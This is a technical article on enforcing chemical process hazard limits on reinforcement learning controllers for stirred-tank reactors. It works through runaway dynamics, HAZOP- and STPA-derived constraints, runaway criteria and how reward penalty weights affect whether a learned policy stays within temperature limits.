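# Enforcing process hazard limits on reinforcement learning controllers for reactors and columns

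## Reinforcement learning, process hazards and the layers that protect a plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Chemical engineers have applied it, mostly in simulation, to reactors, distillation columns, crystallisers and bioreactors. It competes with two established kinds of automatic control in these applications, as Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers calculate each correction from the gap between a measurement and its target value, the setpoint. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a mathematical model of the process to optimise future actions.

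Chemical plants also run under limits that come from hazard studies. A team reviews the design, works out what could go wrong, and sets figures such as the highest safe temperature in a reactor or the highest safe liquid level in a column. These figures are hazard limits, beyond which harm becomes possible. In MPC, engineers can write them into the optimisation. Basic reinforcement learning only maximises a score, so the resulting controller will cross a hazard limit whenever doing so raises its score, unless something in the training or around the finished controller prevents it.

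### A reactor that can run away

The usual test case is the continuous stirred-tank reactor, a well-mixed vessel with feed flowing in and product flowing out at the same rate. Inside, reactant A turns into product B and gives off heat (the reaction is exothermic), while cooling water in a coil or jacket carries heat away. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, an open-source collection of simulated processes for testing learned controllers, describe the reactor with two balances, one for concentration and one for temperature:

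$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q\,(C_{A_f} - C_A)}{V} - v$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q\,(T_f - T)}{V} + \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,v}{\rho C_p} - \frac{UA\,(T - T_c)}{V \rho C_p}$$

Both contain the reaction rate $v$, which depends on concentration and temperature:

$$v = k\,e^{-E_A/(RT)}\,C_A$$

Here $C_A$ is the concentration of A in the tank, $T$ the reactor temperature and $T_c$ the temperature of the cooling water. Feed enters at flow rate $q$ with concentration $C_{A_f}$ and temperature $T_f$, and $V$ is the volume of the tank. The first balance accounts for the A that enters with the feed, leaves with the product and is used up by the reaction. Its last term is the reaction rate, in which $k$ is a rate constant, $E_A$ an activation energy and $R$ the gas constant.

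The three terms in the temperature balance represent the feed warming or cooling the contents, the reaction heating them, and the coolant removing heat. The heat of reaction $\Delta H_R$ is negative for an exothermic reaction, so the middle term is positive. The liquid has density $\rho$ and heat capacity $C_p$, and $UA$ measures how readily heat passes to the coolant.

Heat release can exceed cooling as a reactor warms, because the reaction rate grows exponentially with temperature while cooling, for a given coolant temperature, grows only in proportion to the gap between reactor and coolant. A hotter reactor releases heat faster, which makes it hotter still. In the course notebook *07.04 Simulation of an Exothermic CSTR*, the rate constant changes by three orders of magnitude between 290 K and 400 K.

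The notebook takes its parameter values from a standard textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle. With these values and coolant at 300 K, the reactor balances at 350 K with half of reactant A unreacted. The reaction then releases 2.5 million J a minute, and the coolant removes the same amount. If the temperature rises by one kelvin, the reaction releases roughly 180,000 J more each minute, while the coolant and the now relatively cooler feed together remove only about 74,000 J more. Even after the faster reaction has lowered the concentration of A, the extra release is about 89,000 J a minute, still more than the extra removal. The balance at 350 K is therefore unstable, and only a controller that keeps adjusting the coolant can hold the reactor there.

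At that point, the tank also contains enough unreacted A to heat its contents by about 105 K if all of it reacted without cooling.

### State, action, reward, policy, exploration

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information that describes the process at a given moment. For the reactor, it is $C_A$ and $T$, usually with the current setpoint added. The action is whatever the controller can change, here the coolant temperature. After each action, the process moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward, which is a single number. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025) let the coolant temperature range from 250 K to 350 K. Their reward was the negative squared difference between reactor temperature and setpoint, so its maximum was zero, reached when the two were equal.

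The policy is the learned rule that maps measurements to control actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return matters for a reactor, not just the next reward, because a coolant change that looks good now may leave the temperature swinging ten minutes later.

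Many of the algorithms in process control train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the future return from a given state, or from a given action in that state (the Q-function). After each step, the training program adds the reward received to the critic's estimate for the new state, compares the sum with the critic's old estimate, and corrects the critic by part of the difference. It then shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimated returns. These "model-free" algorithms need only the record of states, actions and rewards, not the equations above, which is much of their appeal for processes that nobody has modelled well.

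The record comes from exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to learn from them. One simple scheme usually picks the action that looks best, but picks a random one with some small probability. For a continuous quantity such as coolant temperature, the policy network often outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the training program draws each action from that curve. After training, engineers can drop the randomness and use the mean.

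On the textbook reactor, a single badly chosen action can quickly raise the temperature. If the reactor is at 350 K and the policy samples a coolant temperature of 350 K, the top of Torraca Neto and colleagues' range, the coolant removes no heat and the reactor would start to warm at about 105 K a minute. This is faster than in most real reactors because the textbook's heat capacity is far below that of water. Training also takes many sampled actions. In their PC-Gym benchmark, Bloor and colleagues gave each algorithm 50,000 time steps, with 60 steps to a 25-minute episode. On a real reactor, that would take about two weeks of round-the-clock operation, much of it under a half-trained policy.

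### The layers of protection

Engineers protect a reactor with layers, so that a later layer can act when an earlier one fails. A well-designed plant does not rely on its controller alone to keep the reactor within its hazard limits.

Regulatory control is the innermost layer. It holds temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their setpoints from minute to minute, and on the stirred tank it is the loop that adjusts the coolant. If the temperature drifts past a first threshold anyway, an alarm sounds in the control room. Operators, the next layer, work out what has happened and then open the cooling fully, cut the feed or shut the unit down by hand. This takes them minutes, which is too slow for a reactor that heats up by 100 K in one minute.

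The next layer after the operators is the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the process down when a measurement reaches a trip limit. On the tank, it might close the feed valve and open an emergency cooling supply, regardless of what the controller is doing. It has its own sensors because one faulty thermometer could otherwise give the controller a wrong reading and disable the trip at the same time. The last layer is pressure relief, in which a valve or bursting disc opens under excess pressure and vents the contents to a safe place. This protects the vessel, but the process is already out of control by the time the device opens.

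A learned controller replaces or supervises part of the innermost layer, so the outer layers still protect the plant. But engineers design trip systems for rare demands, and a policy that reaches the trip limit every week routinely relies on protection intended for equipment failures. Every emergency shutdown and restart also carries its own hazards.

### Where a learned controller can sit

A policy can move valves directly, or it can adjust the setpoints of existing control loops, which then move the valves. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes work of both kinds.

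At the valve level, many researchers keep the PID controller and use learning to improve it. McClement and colleagues trained a program offline on a wide range of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune the controller of a new process. Another group built the PID structure into the policy network. In the simplest design for the stirred tank, the policy sets the coolant temperature directly every few seconds.

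In the higher position, the policy might choose a reactor temperature of 345 K instead of 350 K because electricity is expensive, and a PID loop or an MPC controller would bring the reactor there. In one arrangement in the survey, a learned policy sets an economic schedule and MPC below it handles the constraints. An engineer can easily add some protection by forbidding setpoints near the limit. This protection is incomplete because a reactor can overshoot an acceptable setpoint, and a rapid series of acceptable setpoints can upset the loops below.

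For well-understood processes, Bloor and colleagues favour the higher position, leaving stability to proven controllers. Where good first-principles models are lacking, they think learning control directly from process data fits better. That advice makes sense for performance, but it complicates safety because it gives the policy the most direct control over the processes that engineers can predict least, and several of the methods for enforcing limits depend on a good model.

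### What "safe" can mean

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word for quite different achievements. In their survey Bloor and colleagues sort them along two lines.

One line concerns how strictly the limit holds. Statistical safety means that the process meets its limits on average, and hard safety means that it meets them at every time step. The average version has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process:

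$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d$$

The function $c$ measures violation in state $x_k$ under action $u_k$, and $d$ is the violation budget. Suppose $c$ is 1 for each step above the temperature limit and 0 otherwise, and the budget is an average of one such step per 60-step episode. A policy that stays within the limit for 59 episodes and above it for all of the sixtieth meets this constraint exactly. That may be tolerable for a product-quality target, because good batches can offset a bad one, but 59 safe episodes cannot offset a vessel rupture in the sixtieth.

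Chance constraints, which require a limit to hold with at least a stated probability, lie between the two. A probability that applies to each step is very different from one that applies to the whole episode. If the steps were independent, a 99% probability of staying within the limit at each step would leave a 45% chance of at least one violation in a 60-step episode. Successive temperatures in a reactor are far from independent, so the true figure would differ.

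Methods also differ in when they keep the policy within the limit. A method can do so during training, while the policy explores, but not once the finished policy is in use, or the reverse. For example, a policy trained with a penalty for violations can learn to respect a limit only after crossing it several times.

Bloor and colleagues conclude that process applications typically need hard safety both during and after training. Standard constrained reinforcement learning mostly offers only statistical safety, and only for trained policies.

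Most of the published work trains the controller in a simulator, where a runaway harms nobody. This addresses the concern about exploration as long as learning stops before the policy reaches the plant, but sometimes learning continues there. The survey includes a controller for acidity in open algae ponds that Gil and colleagues first trained on records from a PID controller and then adjusted every day on the real ponds.

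Simulator training also leaves the policy exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it meets in use. Bloor and colleagues trained two policies on the PC-Gym reactor, one with soft actor-critic (SAC) and one with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), while the feed temperature jumped to random values between 330 K and 370 K. Within that range the SAC policy did better, with an average shortfall of 76.58 against a controller with perfect knowledge of the process, compared with 138.97 for DDPG. When they tried a jump to 375 K, 5 K above the training range, the SAC policy overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked. Its shortfall grew to 525.08, compared with 408.3 for DDPG. One disturbance on one simulated reactor proves little about either algorithm in general, but it shows that a policy that performs better within the training range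 can perform worse just outside it.

Hard safety is also difficult because some states satisfy every constraint and yet lead to a violation that no action can prevent (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). The textbook reactor has many such states. Suppose the limit is 365 K, the coolant can go no colder than 295 K, and the reactor is at 360 K with half of the A unreacted. The reaction releases about 5 million J a minute, but full cooling and the feed together remove only about 3.5 million, so the temperature rises by one kelvin every second. To prevent the violation, the controller had to act earlier, while the temperature still looked safe. A method that promises hard safety must therefore keep the process within a smaller set of states, called a control invariant set, where some allowed action can always keep it in the set.

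### Five families of methods

The methods for enforcing hazard limits fall into five families, and the tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues covers the ideas behind all of them.

- Reward penalties, or soft constraints, subtract an amount from the reward when the process crosses a limit, which discourages violations without ruling them out.
- Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the reward subject to a bound on a separate measure of violation, usually an average or a probability.
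- Control barrier functions are functions of the state, non-negative in the safe set, that limit how fast the process may approach the boundary, so that a safety filter can correct any action that would exceed that rate.
- Lyapunov methods use a positive, energy-like function whose steady decrease proves that the process converges to its operating point, a property that Torraca Neto and colleagues distinguish from staying within limits on the way there.
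- Predictive shields run a model forward from each proposed action and hand over to a backup controller when the model cannot show that the action is safe.

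## Turning hazard study findings into constraints: polymerisation and runaway reactions

All five families of methods need hazard limits in mathematical form, but hazard studies mostly produce words, so someone has to translate the findings into constraints a controller can use. The most widely used kind of study is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of experts divides the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram into sections and applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "no" to the process variables in each one. For each deviation that could realistically occur, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards in a table, and recommends changes where the safeguards look too weak.

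### From a HAZOP row to an inequality

In the row "less cooling flow" for the stirred tank with the exothermic reaction, the cause might be a failed pump or a sticking coolant valve. The consequence is a rising temperature, which speeds up the reaction until the reactor runs away. The safeguards are a high-temperature alarm and a trip that closes the feed valve. Poor cooling is a well-known contributor to accidents. The Joint Research Centre's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* includes a case in which the reactor lacked sufficient cooling capacity.

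The first step is to choose a variable. The row concerns coolant flow, but the harm comes from hot reactor contents, so the natural choice is the reactor temperature $T$. Next comes the limit. Chemists find the temperature at which harm begins, for instance through a second reaction, and engineers set the trip far enough below it for the shutdown to work. Suppose that they put the trip at 365 K. The policy should stay below this point by a margin that covers thermometer error and any rise that occurs before a correction takes hold. With 1 K for the first and 4 K for the second, the bound is 360 K, and the row becomes

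$$g(x) = T - 360 \le 0$$

where $x$ is the state of the process.

This margin protects only against small disturbances. If the textbook reactor lost all cooling at 360 K with half of reactant A unreacted, it would warm by more than 3 K a second and reach the trip in under two seconds. The policies in the PC-Gym benchmark act once every 25 seconds, so the trip system must still handle a failed pump, regardless of the policy's constraints.

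The constraint is more useful when the policy itself reduces cooling, a cause that few HAZOP teams would have listed before. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) reports a clear case in a simulated reactor with an initiator feed. The controller's critic estimated the return of each action and how uncertain that estimate was. When the controller used only the return estimates, 13 of 15 runs ended in thermal runaway, with peaks of 553–568 K. No equipment had failed, but the controller had set the coolant to its upper bound of 400 K after a median of 10 hours. The critic's estimate for that action was still its starting assumption, unchanged by any data. When the controller also used the uncertainty, none of the 15 runs failed.

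Temperature is also not the only variable that could represent this row. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, put the limit on heat removal:

$$\phi = q_{req} - q_{max} \le 0$$

Here $q_{req}$ is the heat that the cooling system must remove to keep the reactor at its planned temperature, and $q_{max}$ is the most it can remove. For the textbook reactor with coolant no colder than 295 K, $\phi$ is about −0.25 million J a minute at 350 K with half of A unreacted, so the cooling system has a little capacity left. At 360 K with the same composition, $\phi$ is positive, which means even full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising. The heat constraint rules out this state, but the temperature constraint still permits it.

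### Findings that resist this form

Some HAZOP rows need more than a bound on a current measurement. Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, point out that conventional HAZOP leaves out the size and duration of a failure. Many hazards depend on duration. For example, a product may slowly decompose if it stays above 355 K for more than ten minutes. An engineer can express this limit by adding a timer $z$ to the state, which counts the minutes while the temperature is above 355 K and resets to zero otherwise, and imposing the constraint $z - 10 \le 0$. A limit on how fast the temperature may rise also requires adding a variable to the state, in this case the previous temperature. The policy needs these extra variables as inputs, because otherwise it cannot distinguish the first minute above 355 K from the ninth.

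Unmeasured compositions are harder to handle. The heat constraint depends on how much reactant is in the tank, and Zhou and Matias note that plants do not generally measure composition online. An estimator can infer it from temperatures, flows and a model, but the safety margin must then allow for the estimator's error. Zhou and Matias avoid the estimate by using two controllers. The temperature controller calculates how much cooling is needed, and the second controller adjusts the feed according to that value, cutting it when the cooling system is overloaded. In simulations with wrong model parameters and unmodelled reactions, this conventional scheme finished batches about as quickly as an adaptive form of MPC, though neither method used a learned controller.

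Sequence errors, such as charging a catalyst before the coolant is running, involve no continuous variable that could approach a limit. Engineers usually prevent them with interlocks, logic that keeps a valve shut until certain conditions hold. Designers can build the same logic into a learned controller by removing catalyst charging from its available actions until the coolant is flowing.

The inequality does not protect the reactor when the temperature instrument fails, because the controller calculates $g$ from the measured temperature. If the thermometer sticks at 350 K, $g$ stays at −10 while the reactor heats up. A tighter bound does not help. The plant needs an independent measurement, as it does when a distillation column's level measurement is faulty.

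### A styrene reactor with a HAZOP-derived constraint

Marques and Alvarez built HAZOP findings into a controller, though it used MPC rather than a learned policy. Their simulated plant makes polystyrene in a 3,000-litre stirred tank with a cooling jacket. Styrene, a solvent and an initiator (the compound that starts the polymer chains) flow in continuously. The reaction gives off heat and the contents are viscous.

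They began by simulating three HAZOP deviations without the controller, each at several sizes: hotter feed, more concentrated initiator and warmer coolant entering the jacket. In every case the reactor and jacket temperatures rose, the reaction sped up and the polymer's viscosity fell, which could lead to runaway. They left the causes of the deviations out of the HAZOP table because they wanted to constrain the state of the process, whatever had caused it.

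The recommendation in the table was a "safety index" with an upper bound:

$$S(x) = 200\left(\frac{T}{323.5}\right)^2 + 100\left(\frac{T_C}{305.2}\right)^2 + 25\left(\frac{\eta}{3.89}\right)^2 \le 320$$

$T$ is the reactor temperature, $T_C$ the jacket temperature and $\eta$ the viscosity, each divided by its value at a reference steady state. Subtracting 320 from both sides puts the inequality in the form $g(x) \le 0$. Marques and Alvarez chose the three weights and the threshold "empirically". They gave reactor temperature the largest weight because it matters most for runaway.

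This index shows how a hazard finding can be turned into the wrong constraint. At the reference steady state all three ratios are 1, so $S$ is 325 and the plant already breaks the constraint. If the jacket temperature and viscosity stayed the same, the reactor would have to cool to about 319.4 K to comply. A rise of 8 K adds only 10 points to the index, so an error of five points in the threshold moves the permitted temperature by about 4 K.

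The viscosity term is a bigger problem because low viscosity reduces $S$, even though it is a warning sign, since all the simulated deviations lowered the viscosity. A fall in viscosity from 3.89 to 3.5 would cancel the effect on $S$ of a temperature rise of nearly 4 K. Penalising the distance from the reference value, or only departures in the dangerous direction, would have avoided this.

The constraint's effect also depends on which of the control system's three layers enforces it. An economic optimiser runs about once an hour with a steady-state model, a second layer turns its results into feasible targets, and the MPC adjusts the initiator and coolant flows every few minutes. The safety index is in the hourly optimiser, so nothing enforces it while the temperature is moving between two runs. The MPC has only a band for each output, 323.5–326 K for the reactor temperature, and it can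 leave the band subject to a penalty.

Marques and Alvarez then repeated the three deviations with the full control system in place, introducing each one after 110 hours:

- When the feed warmed from 330 K to 334 K, the controller cut the initiator and increased the coolant flow. The reactor temperature was about 321 K, compared with 331.5 K without the controller.
- When the initiator became more concentrated, the temperature rose from 321.4 K to 322.5 K. The paper gives the new concentration as both 0.658 and 0.689 mol/L, up from 0.589.
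- When the coolant inlet warmed from 295 K to 301 K, the controller reduced both flows to their lower bounds, and the temperature was 323.5 K instead of about 331 K.

These results show that the control system coped with all three deviations. They provide little evidence about the safety constraint, because the comparison is with no controller. A run of the same MPC without the index would have isolated its effect. The temperatures near 321 K, which are below the MPC's own band, suggest that the optimiser moved the reactor to a cooler operating point, as it might if the reference state violated the constraint.

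### Runaway criteria

An empirical threshold like 320 has no direct link to the point at which a reactor becomes unstable. Runaway criteria are attempts to calculate that point from the reactor's equations. Unlike a fixed temperature limit, which depends only on how hot the contents are, they depend on whether a small rise in temperature would keep growing.

One well-known example, from Strozzi and Zaldívar, is the divergence criterion. It adds up how strongly each state variable accelerates or slows its own change. For the textbook reactor the sum is

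$$\mathrm{div} = -\left(\frac{q}{V} + k\,e^{-E_A/(RT)}\right) + \left(\frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,v\,E_A}{\rho C_p R T^2} - \frac{q}{V} - \frac{UA}{V\rho C_p}\right)$$

The first bracket comes from the concentration balance and is always stabilising. In the second, the extra reaction heat from a warmer reactor works against cooling by the feed and the coolant. According to the criterion, the reactor is stable while the sum of the two brackets is negative and unstable when it is positive.

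The divergence is about +2.4 per minute at 350 K with half of A unreacted, and about −5 per minute at 365 K with only 5% of A left. A fixed limit of 360 K allows the first state and forbids the second, although the second has almost nothing left to react. But the divergence criterion assumes constant coolant, so a policy that had to keep the divergence negative could never use the operating point at 350 K, even though a controller can hold it.

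Kähm and Vassiliadis (2018), in *Thermal stability criterion integrated in model predictive control for batch reactors*, found a similar problem in batch reactors, which have no continuous feed or outflow. They simulated fifteen exothermic reactions and noted where each became unstable as they raised the temperature setpoint. In five of them, the cooling was sufficient after the first increase but not after the second. The divergence was positive for most batch processes even during stable operation, which made it unsuitable as a limit. They therefore derived a corrected criterion and added it to MPC as a constraint. The controller could then raise the temperature gradually while the reaction stayed stable, and batches finished sooner.

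Rossi and colleagues had earlier added a penalty to the MPC's objective whenever the reactor entered an unstable regime. Kähm and Vassiliadis also compared their constraint with this approach. When they tried a similar penalty based on their own criterion, they needed a lot of trial and error to scale it, whereas the constraint needed no such scaling.

Researchers have no agreed definition of runaway against which to check these criteria. Kummer (2020), in *Development and application of thermal runaway criteria*, counted an operation as a runaway if more than half of the criteria indicated one, which measures agreement between criteria more than danger. General criteria can also give alarms for a temperature rise that the equipment would tolerate, because they leave out the maximum allowable temperature. Kummer, Varga and Abonyi, in *Genetic programming-based development of thermal runaway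 criteria*, included that temperature and used an evolutionary search to construct equations for particular batch and stirred-tank reactors. These equations gave earlier and more accurate warnings than the well-known criteria. Researchers are still revising the general criteria. Andriani, Pio and colleagues (2026), in *A refined divergence-based runaway detection criterion for tubular reactors*, adapt the divergence approach to tubular reactors.

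Kummer also used runaway criteria inside MPC for semi-batch reactors, which receive feed during the reaction but have no outflow. The prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the controller predicts, was critical. If it is too short, the predicted temperature still looks harmless at the end of the horizon, even though the reactor has already accumulated enough reactant to run away. Kummer set the minimum horizon from the process safety time, which is roughly the time between a deviation and the point where action comes too late.

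### Runaway-aware agents

Fricz, Szatmári and colleagues, including Kummer, then brought runaway criteria into reinforcement learning in *Reactor runaway aware RL Agents for safe reactor operation* (2026). In the slides *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, Kummer describes runaway as a sudden temperature increase and gives runaway criteria as the way to detect it. Kummer also asks how much to penalise an agent for behaving unsafely, which suggests that the criteria enter through a penalty in the reward. The slides list a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

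*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) defines thermal runaway in a polymerisation reactor as a temperature error past −50 degrees. The agent earns reward for reducing its concentration and temperature errors, with a bonus near the setpoint, and receives −1,000 for a runaway. A reactor that far from its target probably can't be recovered, so the critic has to learn from many such episodes which earlier action caused the runaway.

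A penalty tied to a runaway criterion would apply earlier, when the reactor first becomes unstable and colder coolant may still help. It also suits training in a simulator, where every concentration is available exactly, including those a real plant does not measure. Its main drawback is false alarms, because an agent penalised in harmless states will learn to avoid them, and these may be the most productive ones.

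### STPA and constraints that depend on context

HAZOP starts from deviations in process variables, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works backwards. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, analysts turn the losses into safety constraints, identify the controllers that enforce those constraints, and look for ways the controllers could fail. This suits a learned controller because the analysis focuses on control actions. Analysts record the situation along with the action, since an action that is safe in one situation can be unsafe in another.

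Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the four standard types of unsafe control action. On the stirred tank they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary action | The policy leaves the coolant alone while the reactor warms past 355 K | Above 355 K, the policy must lower the coolant temperature |
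| The controller gives a harmful action | The policy warms the coolant while much of A is unreacted | The highest permitted coolant temperature falls as unreacted A increases |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The policy starts the feed before the coolant is running | No feed without a minimum coolant flow |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The policy ends extra cooling before the accumulated A has reacted | Extra cooling continues until A is below a set level |

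The second row shows the difference from a HAZOP-style limit most clearly. Suppose that the reactor must not get any hotter than it is now. The heat balance then gives a bound on the action:

$$T_c \le T - \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,V v - \rho C_p q\,(T - T_f)}{UA}$$

At 350 K with half of A unreacted, the coolant can be no warmer than 300 K. With a fifth of A unreacted, it can be as warm as 330 K. Coolant at 320 K is therefore safe in the second case but not the first, and any single limit on coolant temperature would be too loose for the first case or too strict for the second. The constraint now has the form $g(x, u) \le 0$, where $u$ is the action. To apply it, the controller needs to know the concentration of A.

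### RL-STPA

In STPA, analysts normally examine each component in a diagram of the control system, but a neural network policy has no such components. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the task into phases instead. They train the policy on the whole task, then test it on each phase while varying conditions such as sensor noise or actuator delay. They use the failures to set limits on where the policy may operate and to change its reward and training scenarios, then retrain it and repeat the analysis.

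Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone. One hazard was flying too close to an obstacle, which led to two constraints. The drone had to keep at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and if it came closer, the system had to detect this and prevent a collision. After 20 million training steps, they tested the policy on flights around a tree. It succeeded in every flight without wind and in a breeze of 2.25 m/s. The success rate was 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. The success rate around a cluster of three trees without wind was 90%. They attributed most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, usually too weak.

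The windless flights around the single tree are the most instructive for hazard limits, because all 20 succeeded even though the drone violated the first constraint by coming closer than 0.25 m to the tree. The success rate alone would have hidden these violations. Senczyszyn and colleagues still concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. That conclusion is generous, because even leaving the violations aside, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

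In response to the findings, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with progressively stronger wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not present results from the retrained policy, so it is unknown whether either change worked. They also state that the method offers no formal guarantee, because tests can miss rare failures and a simulator can differ from reality.

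The procedure would carry over to a reactor fairly easily. The phases could be start-up, steady production, a change of product grade and shutdown, with feed temperature or coolant supply in place of wind. But the procedure would again produce penalties and training scenarios. So to enforce the limits, engineers would have to pass the constraints from the analysis to a method that acts on the running controller.

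### The missing link in published work

Very few published studies seem to go all the way from a hazard study of a chemical process to an enforced constraint on a learned policy. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. None dealt with a chemical process. Road vehicles were the most common subject, followed by ships, drones and robots. In chemical engineering, Marques and Alvarez derived a constraint from a HAZOP table but used MPC, while Fricz and colleagues trained agents but defined danger by runaway criteria. Software alone is unlikely to close this gap soon, because fully automated HAZOP is still largely at the research stage, according to the review *AI in chemical engineering* (2026).

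Most tests of learned controllers use limits that the researchers chose themselves, though some of these are well founded. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) uses a reactor based on a real incident and sets the limit at 480 K, where a second, strongly exothermic reaction becomes significant. A standard DDPG agent with a poor starting point exceeded that limit in three of ten test episodes. A hazard team would still have to add the trip point, the margin and the list of failures that the controller must handle.

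## Reward penalties: a stirred-tank reactor and a gas compression train

The simplest way to make a learned controller take account of an inequality such as $T - 360 \le 0$ is to reduce its reward whenever the inequality fails. Constrained training methods exist, but most work in process control still relies on penalties, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Penalties work with almost any learning algorithm and take a few lines of code.

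With $n$ limits, the usual penalised reward is

$$r_{pen}(x,u) = r(x,u) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; g_i(x,u)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $g_i \le 0$ is the $i$-th limit and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. While the process stays within its limits, every term in the sum is zero and the reward is unchanged. Above 360 K, the penalty at each step is $\lambda$ times the number of kelvins over the limit, so at 363 K with $\lambda = 2$ it is 6. An engineer has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how heavily each kelvin of excess counts against whatever the reward measures.

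### When breaking the limit pays

Suppose the reward for the textbook reactor is the amount of product B it makes, in moles per minute. A hotter reactor converts more of its feed. At a steady 360 K, the limit, it makes about 66.7 mol a minute, and at 362 K about 69.6 mol. Ten minutes at 362 K therefore produce 29 mol more than ten minutes at the limit. If $\lambda$ is 1 per kelvin per minute, the penalty for those ten minutes is 20, and the policy gains 9 by breaking the limit. If $\lambda$ is 2, the penalty is 40 and the policy loses 11.

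Small changes in the weight have a large effect on the best steady temperature. Near 360 K, each extra kelvin adds about 1.5 mol a minute, so with any weight above 1.5 the best temperature is the limit itself. It rises to about 362 K with a weight of 1.4, and to about 371 K with a weight of 1, well past the 365 K trip. The weight also has to scale with the reward. If the reward is money and the price of the product doubles, engineers who retrain the policy have to double the weight too.

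The shape of the penalty also matters. Some researchers square the violation, which gives a smoother function for training. But a squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so small violations barely reduce the reward. On the same reactor, the best temperature is about 0.7 K above the limit with a squared penalty of weight 1, and still 0.07 K above with a weight of 10. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem exactly, while certain penalties with a sharp corner need only a finite one under additional conditions. The function $\max(0, g)$ has such a corner.

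### When a violation is too rare to matter

A larger penalty weight fixes the first example. It works less well when violations are rare, because training maximises the expected return, which multiplies each penalty by its probability.

A cautious policy might run the reactor at 355 K and a bolder one at 359 K, both below the 360 K limit. The bolder policy makes about 6.5 mol a minute more, or roughly 160 mol over a 25-minute episode. If the cooling falters once in 1,000 episodes, the cautious policy has enough room to stay below 360 K, but the bolder one ends up 20 K above it for five minutes. With $\lambda = 2$ the penalty for that event is 200, which averages only 0.2 per episode, compared with a gain of roughly 160 per episode. The bolder policy therefore earns a much higher average reward, even though on a plant that runs around the clock it would overheat the reactor about once every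 17 days.

The cautious policy would be the better one only if the weight exceeded about 1,600. At that weight, the penalty for a harmless overshoot of 0.1 K for one minute equals the bolder policy's whole gain in an episode, so training would push the policy far from the limit even when nothing is wrong. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a weight large enough to guarantee a chance constraint. This weight is inversely proportional to the permitted probability of violation, so lowering that probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the weight by 100.

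The rare event may also never occur during training. A run of 50,000 steps, the length in the PC-Gym benchmark, contains 833 episodes of 60 steps. If the cooling falters in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 43% chance that it never falters during training. In that case no penalty weight, however large, affects the policy.

### What a large enough weight guarantees

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) provides the best theoretical case for penalties. It considers deterministic processes, in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state, with a fixed penalty $p$ for entering a set of failure states. It examines when the policy with the highest penalised return is also the best of the policies that never fail.

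Their answer uses the largest control invariant set. Outside it the process is doomed, because actions can only delay the failure. Let $T_f$ be the longest time, in steps, that any policy can put off the failure. A policy that leaves the set can collect at most some return $A$, and then incurs the penalty, which the discount factor shrinks to no less than $\gamma^{T_f} p$. A policy that stays inside earns at least some return $B$. Leaving some details aside, staying inside is always better when

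$$p > \frac{A - B}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

The right-hand side is finite, so a large enough penalty always exists, and any larger one works too. With such a penalty, the optimal policy obeys the limit and performs as well as the best safe policy.

The threshold can be very high because the discount factor shrinks a distant penalty. If failure can take 60 steps, dividing by $\gamma^{T_f}$ multiplies the threshold by 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and by more than 550 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked failures. This is another reason to tie a reactor's penalty to a runaway criterion instead of the trip.

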